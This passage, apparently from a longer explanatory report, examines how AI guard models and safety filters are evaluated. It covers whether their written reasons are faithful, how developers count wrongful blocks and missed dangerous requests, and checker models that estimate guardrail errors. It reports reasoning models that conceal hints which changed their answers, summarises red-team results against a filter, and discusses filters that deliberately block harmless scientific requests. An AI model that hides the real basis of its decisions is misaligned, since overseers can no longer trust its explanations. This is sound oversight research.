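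Outside researchers can sometimes draw a better sample when posts are public. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers, including GPT-5.1, in several languages on labelled samples that represent what people post. Researchers can use such a sample to estimate the precision and recall GPT-5.1 would have on a platform's posts. The platform's own error rate also depends on its thresholds, its human reviewers and which posts it removes before researchers can collect them.

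## Guard models that write reasons for their decisions

The researchers who tested classifiers on reclaimed slurs mostly had to judge them by their decisions alone. Some newer classifiers also write out their reasoning before giving a decision. Many of these are *guardrails*, or guard models, which screen an AI system's inputs or outputs for danger. The argument for written reasoning is that a deployer who cannot follow the billions of numbers inside a model can read a few sentences, compare them with the content policy and see where the model went wrong.

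Having a guard model write its reasoning before its decision is better than asking a chatbot to explain itself afterwards, because the guard model can at least use the reasoning when it decides. A language model writes text in order, and each word can depend only on what came before. Justin Fox told ChatGPT to start with "Yes." or "No." and then explain, so the written explanation could not have affected the answer.

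### A good reason that is not the real one

A written reason may persuade its reader, describe the content accurately, apply the policy correctly, or faithfully reflect what produced the decision. It can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose an online marketplace forbids private gun sales, and somebody posts "Hunting rifle, $200, message me." The classifier marks the post as forbidden and writes, "This post offers a firearm for private sale, which the policy prohibits." This reason is convincing and true, but it is unfaithful if the classifier is reacting to the phrase "message me" because most of the gun adverts in its training data ended with it.

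A moderator who reviews the post will rightly confirm the removal. But the classifier would also flag a bicycle advert that ended with "message me", and it would let through "Will swap shotgun for guitar". The moderator could not predict either mistake from the reason the classifier wrote about the rifle.

### Do the cited details exist?

Anyone who can see the content can fairly easily check whether the factual claims in a reason are true. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for guard models that judge memes. A language model splits each reason into single factual claims, such as "the man is holding a bottle", and leaves out opinions. A second model then checks each claim against the image, with a yes or no answer. The score is the share of claims it confirms.

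The researchers tested eight methods of producing reasons on five base models and four collections of memes. When they simply asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to explain its decisions, the checker confirmed 73% to 81% of the facts, depending on the collection. A version more than four times as large scored slightly lower on all four collections. More elaborate methods often improved the decisions but made the reasons worse. One method turns the meme into a written description and then reasons about the description. It raised the larger model's accuracy on memes about COVID-19 from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of confirmed facts fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

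Some false details in a guard model's reasons matter more than others. One meme showed a man with a bottle of bleach and a caption calling it medicine that kills the virus. A guard model described the bleach as cough drops and called the meme harmless. In another meme, it mistook a spray bottle for hand sanitizer but still correctly labeled the meme harmful.

Even a reason with no invented details can be wrong about what the content means. Wang and colleagues checked whether such reasons named the right target, type of harm or stance. One of the base models, Qwen3-8B-VL, gave the wrong target, type of harm or stance for between 14% and 45% of the memes it had correctly called harmful. A test that scored only the labels would have counted these answers as correct.

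These figures depend on AI checkers, and the one that looked at the images belongs to the same Qwen family as the guard models. The standard also overstates the problem a little. For example, one guard model correctly wrote that Chris Barrie played a character shown in a still from the TV comedy *Red Dwarf*, but this counted as unsupported because the image shows no credits.

The researchers also trained a guard model with rewards for confirmed facts, and the share rose to between 94.5% and 97.8%. The rewards came from the same kind of checking procedure as the final score, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the checker. The trained model labelled the bleach meme correctly, but its reason mentions only "a product". Vague reasons contain fewer false facts but give readers less to check.

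### Does the decision follow from the reason?

A guard model may describe a request as dangerous and then label it safe, or do the reverse. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score how well each decision follows from its reason. The score is 10 when the reason fully supports the decision and at most 3 when the two contradict each other. It combines this score with another for how well the reason applies the policy. Outputs with low combined scores tended to have less accurate labels.

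They then trained guard models on reasons that had scored well. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on requests rose from 8.02 to 9.39, and F1 rose from 69.9 to 81.6 out of 100. It is hard to tell from an average how often the worst failures happen. An average of 9.4 could mean that nearly every output scored 9 or 10, or that 92.5% scored 10 and the other 7.5% were flat contradictions that scored 2. Another training method produced a higher average score than ConsisGuard (9.65) but a slightly lower F1 (80.7), so better agreement doesn't guarantee better decisions.

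*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model that writes a case that the request is safe, a case that it is unsafe and a short comparison of the two before it decides. Two annotators each read 200 outputs and found that the comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. Some of the other 15% may have failed to agree only because the comparison was cut off at its limit of 40 tokens, or about 30 words.

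A deployer can easily detect such mismatches and send those decisions to a person. But a match is only weak evidence that the written reason reflects how the model reached its decision. ConsisGuard's training data came from a larger model that was given each text with its correct label and wrote a reason for that label. A model trained on such examples learns to justify decisions, and it could write an equally good justification for a decision it had reached in some other way.

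### Can another model predict the decision from the reason?

One way to test whether a classifier's reasons are informative is to see if a second model can use them to predict its decisions. The test needs a baseline, because the second model may be able to predict the decisions from the content alone. If it gets 80 out of 100 decisions right from the content and 82 when it also sees the reasons, the reasons have added very little. The tester should also delete any sentence that just states the decision.

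*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on RealGuard, an unusual guard model that reasons in internal numbers without writing anything down. If somebody wants an explanation, a separate small model, the decoder, writes one from those numbers and the text under review. Writing explanations only on request saves time, since the largest version of RealGuard decides in 57 milliseconds and an explanation takes another 245.

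An AI evaluator judged 87.7% of the explanations for the largest version acceptable. People who checked 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with the evaluator 94.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues also trained a decoder that saw only the text, not the guard model's internal reasoning, and 83.8% of its explanations were acceptable. Acceptability therefore mostly measures whether an explanation fits the content, and is weak evidence that the explanation faithfully describes how the guard model decided.

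The prediction test gave a similar result. The evaluator, which could also consult the text, predicted the labels with an F1 of 83.9 from the full decoder's explanations and 82.3 from the text-only decoder's. The researchers compared its predictions with the correct labels rather than with the guard model's own decisions, so an explanation could score well by pointing to the right answer when the guard model had given the wrong one.

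The decoder learned to reproduce shortened versions of explanations that came with the training data and supported the correct labels, so its training didn't teach it to report the guard model's reasoning either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful to a reviewer without being faithful.

They also give an example of an explanation justifying a mistake. A user asked, "Is digoxen fatal?" and an AI assistant replied that it is not. The user probably meant digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in an overdose. RealGuard labelled the reply unharmful, and the decoder wrote that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications".

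### Does the decision change when the cited feature changes?

A tester can check faithfulness more directly by changing the feature given in the reason. In the marketplace example, that feature is a firearm, so the tester replaces "Hunting rifle" with "Bicycle" and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still marks the post as forbidden, the firearm did not produce the decision.

Islam and colleagues did something similar by deletion. ARBITER quotes the phrases that made it call a request unsafe. The researchers took requests it had correctly called unsafe, deleted the first quoted phrase, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, and ran the model again each time. If p is the probability the model gave to "unsafe" before a deletion and q the probability afterwards, the measure over n requests is

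average drop = [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)] / n

A large drop in the probability means that the decision depended on the quoted phrases, and the researchers conclude that ARBITER's decisions did. But deleting words can also garble the request, which might itself lower the probability. A tester can control for this by deleting equally long phrases that the model did not quote and comparing the two drops.

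The test can also wrongly make a reason look unfaithful. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, a classifier may react to both but cite only the slur. Deleting the slur leaves the threat, so the decision stays the same even though the slur contributed to it.

Testing the cited feature also doesn't reveal influences the model didn't mention. Replacing the rifle with a bicycle would show that the stated reason was wrong, but the tester would still have to think of testing "message me". Researchers avoid this problem by introducing an influence themselves and checking whether the model mentions it.

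*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models, which write long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user suggesting an answer. Young then counted how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the answer.

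The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The result depends even more on where the tester looks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though they may just leave most of their notes out of a short answer. Either way, a deployer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

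Young tested models on multiple-choice questions rather than content moderation, and did not include the strongest closed models of 2026. But moderation systems receive similar hints, since a user's report suggests that a post breaks the rules. A deployer could run the same posts with and without a note that somebody had reported them, and check whether the model's reasons mention the note whenever it changes the decision.

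### Does the reasoning affect the decision at all?

Na (2026) asked whether guard models need to reason in the first place.

 For *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na trained the same base models twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write a reason and then a label, and once to give only the label. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with GuardReasoner, an existing guard model that writes reasons, and added their version with hidden reasoning. The scores are F1, averaged over spotting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals:

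| Model | Reason, then label | Label only | Hidden reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 | – |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 | – |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 82.04 | 81.50 | 82.69 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 82.78 | 82.98 | 84.41 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 83.61 | 82.95 | 85.02 |

The first two rows are Na's. Writing reasons lowered T5-base's score by seven points and changed the other models' scores by less than a point in either direction. The GuardReasoner models had already learned to write reasons before this training, so their label-only versions may still have benefited from that earlier learning.

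Islam and colleagues report larger effects. Models trained in the ordinary way with simple written reasoning had a lower F1 than label-only models in all nine comparisons. ARBITER, which writes arguments for both sides and is trained with more weight on the final label, beat the label-only model in eight of the nine. But the comparison includes no label-only model trained the way ARBITER was, so the gain may not come from the reasoning.

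Writing reasons may also make a guard model harder to tune. Na set two models to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless content. At that setting, a small label-only model caught 44.8% of the harmful content, and a reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning model's confidence, which is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and so leaves little room to separate doubtful cases from clear ones. The two models also differ in design, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

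Small accuracy gains don't prove that the reasons are unfaithful, because a model could reason its way to an answer it would have reached anyway. Na therefore had the reasoning model write new reasons for the same inputs. The majority verdict over several attempts differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs, which Na takes as a sign that the model decides first and justifies the decision afterwards. But a model that reasoned its way to a verdict each time could also be this consistent. A stronger test would give the model a reason for the opposite verdict and see whether its verdict changed to match.

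### Looking inside the model

Na also looked for the decision in the model's internal activity. A model computes a long list of numbers at each word it writes. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts something about the model from a weighted sum of these numbers. Na fitted a probe to the numbers at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to those from near the start of the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 at both points.

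This is better evidence than repeating the reasoning, because it suggests that the model had reached its verdict before it wrote its reason. It isn't conclusive, because an average can stay at 0.67 while individual cases move up and down, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The probe also can't show what led to the verdict. In the marketplace example, it might show that the classifier had reached "forbidden" before it wrote anything about firearms, but not whether the rifle or "message me" was responsible.

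Wang, Chu and colleagues used causal tracing, which looks for the internal components that affect a particular output. They found that partly different components affect the reason and the decision, which may help explain why the two sometimes disagree. When they added training to align the two sets of components, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 rose by about half a point on requests and nearly a point on answers. They do not claim that these components explain everything the model does.

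Both methods require running the model and recording its internal activity. A deployer with the staff and hardware can do this with an open model such as Llama or Qwen. Mason City's school district and Fox could not have done it with ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't give its users that access. OpenAI could do it, and so could an auditor it gave the model to. The research also used fairly small models, and ConsisGuard's had at most 8 billion parameters.

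### When an unfaithful reason still helps

Any written reason contains claims about the content and the policy, and a reviewer who has both can check those claims, regardless of what produced the decision. When the classifier flags the bicycle advert, it has to write a reason, and a moderator will notice that the policy doesn't mention bicycles. A pharmacist who read that the reply about digoxen was "factual information" would know that it was not. Michael McDonald used ChatGPT's reasons in this way when he objected to cancelling humanities grants.

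Reviewing a guard model's written reasons works only if the reviewer can see the content, the reason is specific enough to be shown wrong, and the reviewer can overrule the decision, which McDonald could not do. The model also has to give reasons for what it allows, or reviewers will have no explanation of why it let the shotgun through.

If a deployer wants only claims to check, the classifier doesn't need to write them, because the results from RealGuard's text-only decoder suggest that another model can do it nearly as well. Na recommends adding a reason after the decision, and only when somebody asks for one. This saves the time spent writing reasons nobody reads. ARBITER took about 0.66 seconds per request, while a comparable model without reasoning took 0.07.

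Reviewers may also approve a mistake because the reason given for it is well written. The deployer can measure this by showing two groups of reviewers the same wrong decisions, giving the reasons to only one group, and counting how many each group approves. If the group with reasons approves more, the deployer should have reviewers make their own decision before they see the reason.

Checking whether a model's stated reasons are true is not enough when people need to know what caused its decision, for example to predict the next one or to find out whether a person's ethnicity affected it. ChatGPT cleared one humanities grant about veterans and flagged another, and the reasons it gave could both be true of the projects without showing whether ethnicity caused the different results.

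## Filters on dangerous requests, and a second model that estimates their errors

AI developers run guardrails against requests that could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These requests can be harder to label than a meme recommending bleach as medicine, which anyone can see is harmful. A reviewer with the request, the policy and plenty of time may still not know the right label.

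### A label that is a forecast

A marketplace post either offers a gun or doesn't, but a request for help with growing a virus is dangerous only if the answer would help someone cause harm. Whoever labels the request therefore has to predict the effects of answering it. That prediction can seldom be checked later, because the developer rarely learns what people did with an answer, and nobody can know what would have happened if a blocked request had been answered.

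Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how similar good and bad uses can look. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either could come from a researcher or someone planning an attack.

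Few people can make such forecasts well. Members of a community can label posts that contain slurs against them, but judging whether a laboratory method brings someone closer to a weapon takes a specialist. The specialist can't publish all the reasoning, because a list of dangerous requests that explains why each one is dangerous would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't relabel the examples to see whether they agree.

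The right decision also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs 1 unit and letting a dangerous one through costs L units. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, blocking it costs 1 − p on average and allowing it costs p × L. Blocking is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 10,000, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. It could then be working as intended even if most of the people it blocks are innocent. So low precision, though a sign of a bad spam filter, doesn't necessarily mean that a filter on weapons research is bad.

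Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with almost all biology questions blocked. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that it blocks on purpose even though they are very probably harmless.

The correct answer can also depend on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners may use that biology model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra says the model was trained to be more conservative with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. As with reclaimed slurs, a checker who has only the text may lack some of the information that determines the label.

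### How developers count the mistakes

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a two-stage filter on hacking requests. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and forwards whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads those conversations, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block them. The filter blocks a dangerous request only if both stages catch it. If the probe forwards 95% of dangerous requests and the second stage blocks 95% of those, the filter catches about 90%.

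To look for wrongly allowed requests, Anthropic ran the filter on a collection of harmful examples and measured its recall, the share it caught. Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturate[s]" this test, meaning it caught all or nearly all of the examples. The result doesn't cover harmful requests that nobody thought to include. The test also can't show whether a new filter is better than one that already catches every example.

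To look for wrongly blocked requests, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations between users and two older models. A language model judged which ones were purely defensive, such as those about patching a known flaw. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

Another sample covered searches for software flaws. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1's users look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often an attacker's technique. The sample came from traffic flagged by Anthropic's monitoring probes, so it can't include conversations the probes didn't flag. A language model again supplied the labels, so any mistake that both it and the filter made would not have counted as an error. Having human specialists check the labels would have been useful, but would have meant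 some loss of privacy for users.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from looser rules than its predecessor's, which allow Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws. Loosening the rules can reduce false positives without making a filter any better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" in two senses. In the system card, it means a use that the filter is not intended to block, which seems to exclude harmless requests within the safety margin. In the biology announcement, it includes those requests. Anyone comparing the two filters would first have to find out which sense applies to each figure.

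When the biology filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead (a "fallback"). In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. Fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks became 150. If the new filter still stops everything Anthropic wants stopped, at most 150 of the original 1,000 requests should have been blocked, so the launch filter's precision was at most 15%. But fallbacks would also fall if the new filter let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. The announcement gives no figure for how many of these requests the new filter misses.

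Sometimes the reference labels are wrong. OpenAI traced a poor score in its tests of GPT-5.5 to requests to translate forbidden text. Its policy allows such requests.

Automatic labels are especially weak for rare events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of the model's answers in 100,000 would break the company's rules on harassment. To produce the estimate, OpenAI had the model write a new final answer to old conversations and used software to label the results. If the software wrongly labels one acceptable answer in 10,000 as a violation, it produces about 10 false cases per 100,000 answers, which is more than the total OpenAI reported. The company warns that the labels may lack precision for rare behaviour. The estimate covers the model's own answers, not a filter, but filters face the same difficulty.

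### What outside testers can find

Outside testers mainly look for dangerous requests that get through. For Fable 5.1, the testing company 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it considered usable for an attack. Another testing company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Because only 100 harmful questions were tested, the true success rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%.

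Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy permitted the individual requests in all 11. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in, though Fable 5.1 did not produce any of the exploits alone. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved comparable results. The filter may have made no mistakes under the policy in those four sessions, but it is less clear whether it made any when judged by the harm the policy is meant to prevent. Anthropic both wrote the policy and decided that the requests complied with it.

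These testers could send requests and see what came back. Like the outside tests on slurs, their tests can reveal failures but not how common they are in real use.

### How a blocked researcher can object

When a security researcher's request triggers Fable 5.1's filter, an older model usually answers instead. The researcher can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for fuller access to other Claude models. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission can apply for a higher tier. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. It reviews each organisation applying for the highest tier together with the US government, and has no target time for these decisions.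 Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

An application tests whether the researcher is trustworthy, not whether the filter was right. Anthropic can also refuse an honest applicant. An earlier version of the programme's page lists some of the factors Anthropic considers, including the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

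Researchers already in the programme can contest a particular block. In an email that a recipient made public, Anthropic (2026) offers a form for reporting suspected false positives and promises that its team will review the block. These reports are valuable because they come from people who know what they were trying to do, but like other appeals, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

In biology, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Anthropic told applicants to a grant programme for rare disease research that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

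Users who lose their accounts may have fewer options. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter of cybersecurity staff complains that OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with a form reply. The recruiter had pasted in candidates' résumés, which contained terms such as "penetration testing". Nobody has confirmed the story, and a person may have read the appeal despite the form reply. If the story is true, anyone who read the résumés could have spotted the mistake.

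### Checking decisions on requests nobody may read

Some customers don't let the developer's staff read their requests. For example, eligible companies can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. The operator of a guardrail can then count the blocked requests, but nobody can label a sample to find out how many were blocked correctly.

In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose a way to check such decisions. A second model, here called the checker, receives a request and the guardrail's decision on it, and estimates whether the decision is right. The checker doesn't need access to the inside of the guardrail, and it learns only from other texts that people are allowed to read.

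The researchers collected 13 public datasets with about 46,500 texts. Two contain harmful requests, one contains attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and one contains attempts to extract information. Four contain malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system might read, such as an email. Another four are mixed, and one, OpenOrca, has only harmless requests. The researchers ran three guardrails on every text and recorded whether each decision matched the dataset's label.

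Like Fomin, they then held out each dataset in turn, prepared the checker on the other 12, and tested it on the held-out one.

The table gives averages in which each dataset counts equally:

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Best checker's accuracy | Guardrail errors it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% | 84% | 72% |
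| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 7% | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 6% | 83% | 62% |

The best checker in each row was GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, given instructions and ten labelled examples. A checker that accepted every decision would be right as often as the guardrail, 58% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 11 to 26 percentage points more often.

The best checker did better than blind trust on only six of the 13 datasets for Qwen3Guard, and on 11 for Granite Guardian, where OpenOrca was one of the two exceptions. When a guardrail is nearly always right, a checker that sometimes doubts correct decisions can easily introduce more errors than it corrects. This matters because most requests to a real service are harmless, as they are in OpenOrca. Most of the other texts were attacks on AI systems, so the results also provide little evidence of how well a checker would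 judge a virologist's questions.

### The checker is another classifier

With only two labels, anyone who knows a guardrail's decision and whether it is right also knows the correct label:

| Guardrail's decision | Checker's verdict | Label this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Right | Safe |
| Safe | Wrong | Dangerous |
| Dangerous | Right | Dangerous |
| Dangerous | Wrong | Safe |

The checker's verdict is correct exactly when the label it implies is correct, so a checker that judges 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions correctly also labels 84% of the texts correctly. An operator could replace the guardrail with the checker if it could afford to run such a large model on every request. Much of the 26-point gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task than a much smaller model. The gain was smaller with the two stronger guardrails, which fits that explanation.

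GPT-5.4's implied labels were right for 84%, 79% or 83% of the texts, depending on which guardrail's decisions it saw. Those decisions may have influenced its labels, though the examples in its instructions also differed. The paper doesn't include a test in which GPT-5.4 labels the same texts without seeing any decision, so it is hard to know how much seeing the decisions helped or hurt its accuracy.

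Since the checker is a classifier, it needs checking for the same reasons as the guardrail, and so would a third model. The checker still helps when it and the guardrail make different mistakes, because they will disagree about some of the texts that one of them gets wrong, but it doesn't help where both are wrong. Faulkner and colleagues found some failures shared by several of their checkers, and they warn against treating the method as a universally reliable monitor.

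### Setting aside the doubtful decisions

A checker can be useful even if many of its verdicts are wrong, provided it is more confident in the right ones. If it estimates the probability that each decision is correct, the operator can accept the decisions with the highest probabilities and set the rest aside, which researchers call *abstention*. GPT-5.4 returned verdicts without probabilities, so the researchers used smaller models here, most of which they had trained on the labelled datasets.

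Before any sorting, between 33% and 44% of the decisions were wrong, depending on the guardrail. The best checkers could keep 37.5% to 52% of the decisions with an error rate of 15% among those kept. For an error rate of 10%, they could keep only 24% to 36%.

The operator still has to handle the decisions it sets aside. Suppose 330 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the operator accepts 520 of the 1,000 with an error rate of 15%. The accepted group contains 78 mistakes, so the other 480 decisions contain 252, which is more than half of that group. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a stronger and more expensive automated evaluator, where the privacy rules permit it. A person could also decide them if the customer agreed.

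A more serious problem with the 15% is that the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see where to set the cut-off. An operator who cannot read the traffic would have to borrow a cut-off from other data and hope that it still worked. The checkers' probabilities were a poor guide on unfamiliar datasets, where even the best checker's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Decisions that a checker considers 85% likely to be right might be right only 65% of the time.

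Some customers don't want a second model to read their requests either, so the researchers tested a checker that sees only a fingerprint of each text. To make the fingerprint, software removes personal details, turns the text into 3,072 numbers, keeps only the sign of each number, and adds random noise. So little information survived that, at an error rate of 10%, the checker could keep only 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of those from the other two guardrails.

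### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The checker misses some of the guardrail's errors and doubts some of its correct decisions, so the share of decisions it doubts is not a reliable estimate of the guardrail's error rate. An operator that knows how often each mistake happens can correct the figure, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let e be the guardrail's true error rate, c the share of errors that the checker catches, and f the share of correct decisions that it wrongly doubts. The share of all decisions that it doubts is

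q = c·e + f·(1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the checker flags as errors 70% of wrong decisions, 10% of correct ones and 22% of all decisions. The error rate is then (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. Out of 1,000 decisions, 200 would be wrong and 800 correct. The checker would flag 140 of the wrong ones and 80 of the correct ones, for a total of 220, which matches the 22%.

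Suppose the checker catches only 50% of errors on new content, perhaps because it has never encountered requests of that kind. The same 22% then implies an error rate of 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the checker marks 150 of the 300 wrong ones and 70 of the 700 correct ones as doubtful. The total is again 220, so the operator can't tell the two cases apart.

The estimate is also sensitive to the other kind of mistake:

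| Errors caught | Correct decisions doubted | Error rate if the checker doubts 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 70% | 5% | 26% |
| 70% | 15% | 13% |

If a checker doubted correct decisions as often as wrong ones, the formula would divide by zero, and an operator couldn't estimate the number of errors from the number of doubts. The best checkers in *CorrectGuard* were far better than that, but their results varied sharply between datasets, so an operator can't safely assume that a catch rate measured on old texts will hold for new ones.

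### A small sample that people label

People can remove this uncertainty by labelling a fairly small random sample of the actual traffic. The checker can make the sampling more efficient by sorting the traffic into bins, as Wei and colleagues did with posts using a second classifier.

Suppose that a guardrail has made 100,000 decisions, and that the checker doubts 22,000 and trusts 78,000. People label a random 100 of the doubted decisions and find that 68 are wrong. They also label 300 of the trusted decisions and find that 57, or 19%, are wrong. The overall error rate is the average of the two results, weighted by the size of each group:

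0.22 × 68% + 0.78 × 19% = 29.8%

The margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±4.5 for 400 decisions drawn without using the checker. The improvement is small because this checker is poor. If it caught 70% of errors and the true error rate were 20%, sorting would cut the margin from about 3.9 points to 3.1. As with Wei and colleagues' bins, even a poor checker doesn't bias the estimate.

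The operator can also use the same 400 labels to measure how well the checker works on this traffic. Of every 100 decisions, about 30 are errors, and about 15 of those are in the group the checker doubted (0.22 × 68%), so the checker catches about half of the errors. The operator can use this catch rate in the formula instead of an assumed one, such as 70%, and draw a fresh sample when the requests or the guardrail change.

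The labels are only as reliable as the people who assign them. For requests about hacking or biology, that means paying specialists and having two of them separately label some of the same requests to see how often they agree.

A sample of this size is also too small to measure how many dangerous requests get through when such requests are rare. For example, a guardrail might allow a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. A checker that marks 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones as likely errors would mark 70 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Specialists who read 1,000 of the marked requests would find fewer than one dangerous request on average. A much stricter cut-off might leave a list short enough to read, but it would miss more of the dangerous requests. As with flagged posts, wrongful blocks are far easier to count than dangerous requests that get through.

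### When nobody may read even a sample

Where a contract allows no human readers, the operator can still publish a range of possible error rates. Suppose tests on other datasets suggest that the checker catches between 50% and 70% of errors and wrongly doubts between 5% and 15% of correct decisions. If it doubts 22% of the guardrail's decisions, the guardrail's error rate could be anywhere from 13% to 38%. This range could still be wrong if the customer's requests are unlike those in the datasets. Faulkner and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method for ranking decisions rather than for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

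The operator could also send its own test requests with known labels through the same system. This would catch a broken guardrail without exposing anyone's data, but it would measure performance only on those requests.

The estimate could also use traffic from people who have agreed to share it. When OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 would break its rules, it analysed conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. But users who refuse may ask about different things, and a company that pays to keep its requests secret probably makes unusual ones.

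The customer may at least read its own requests. Anthropic is planning a system in which business customers keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Such a customer could have its own specialists label 400 decisions and send the developer only the totals, which would show the error rate without revealing any requests. This would work best for wrongful blocks, which the customer wants fixed. A customer whose staff were misusing the model would have little reason to report requests the guardrail should have stopped.
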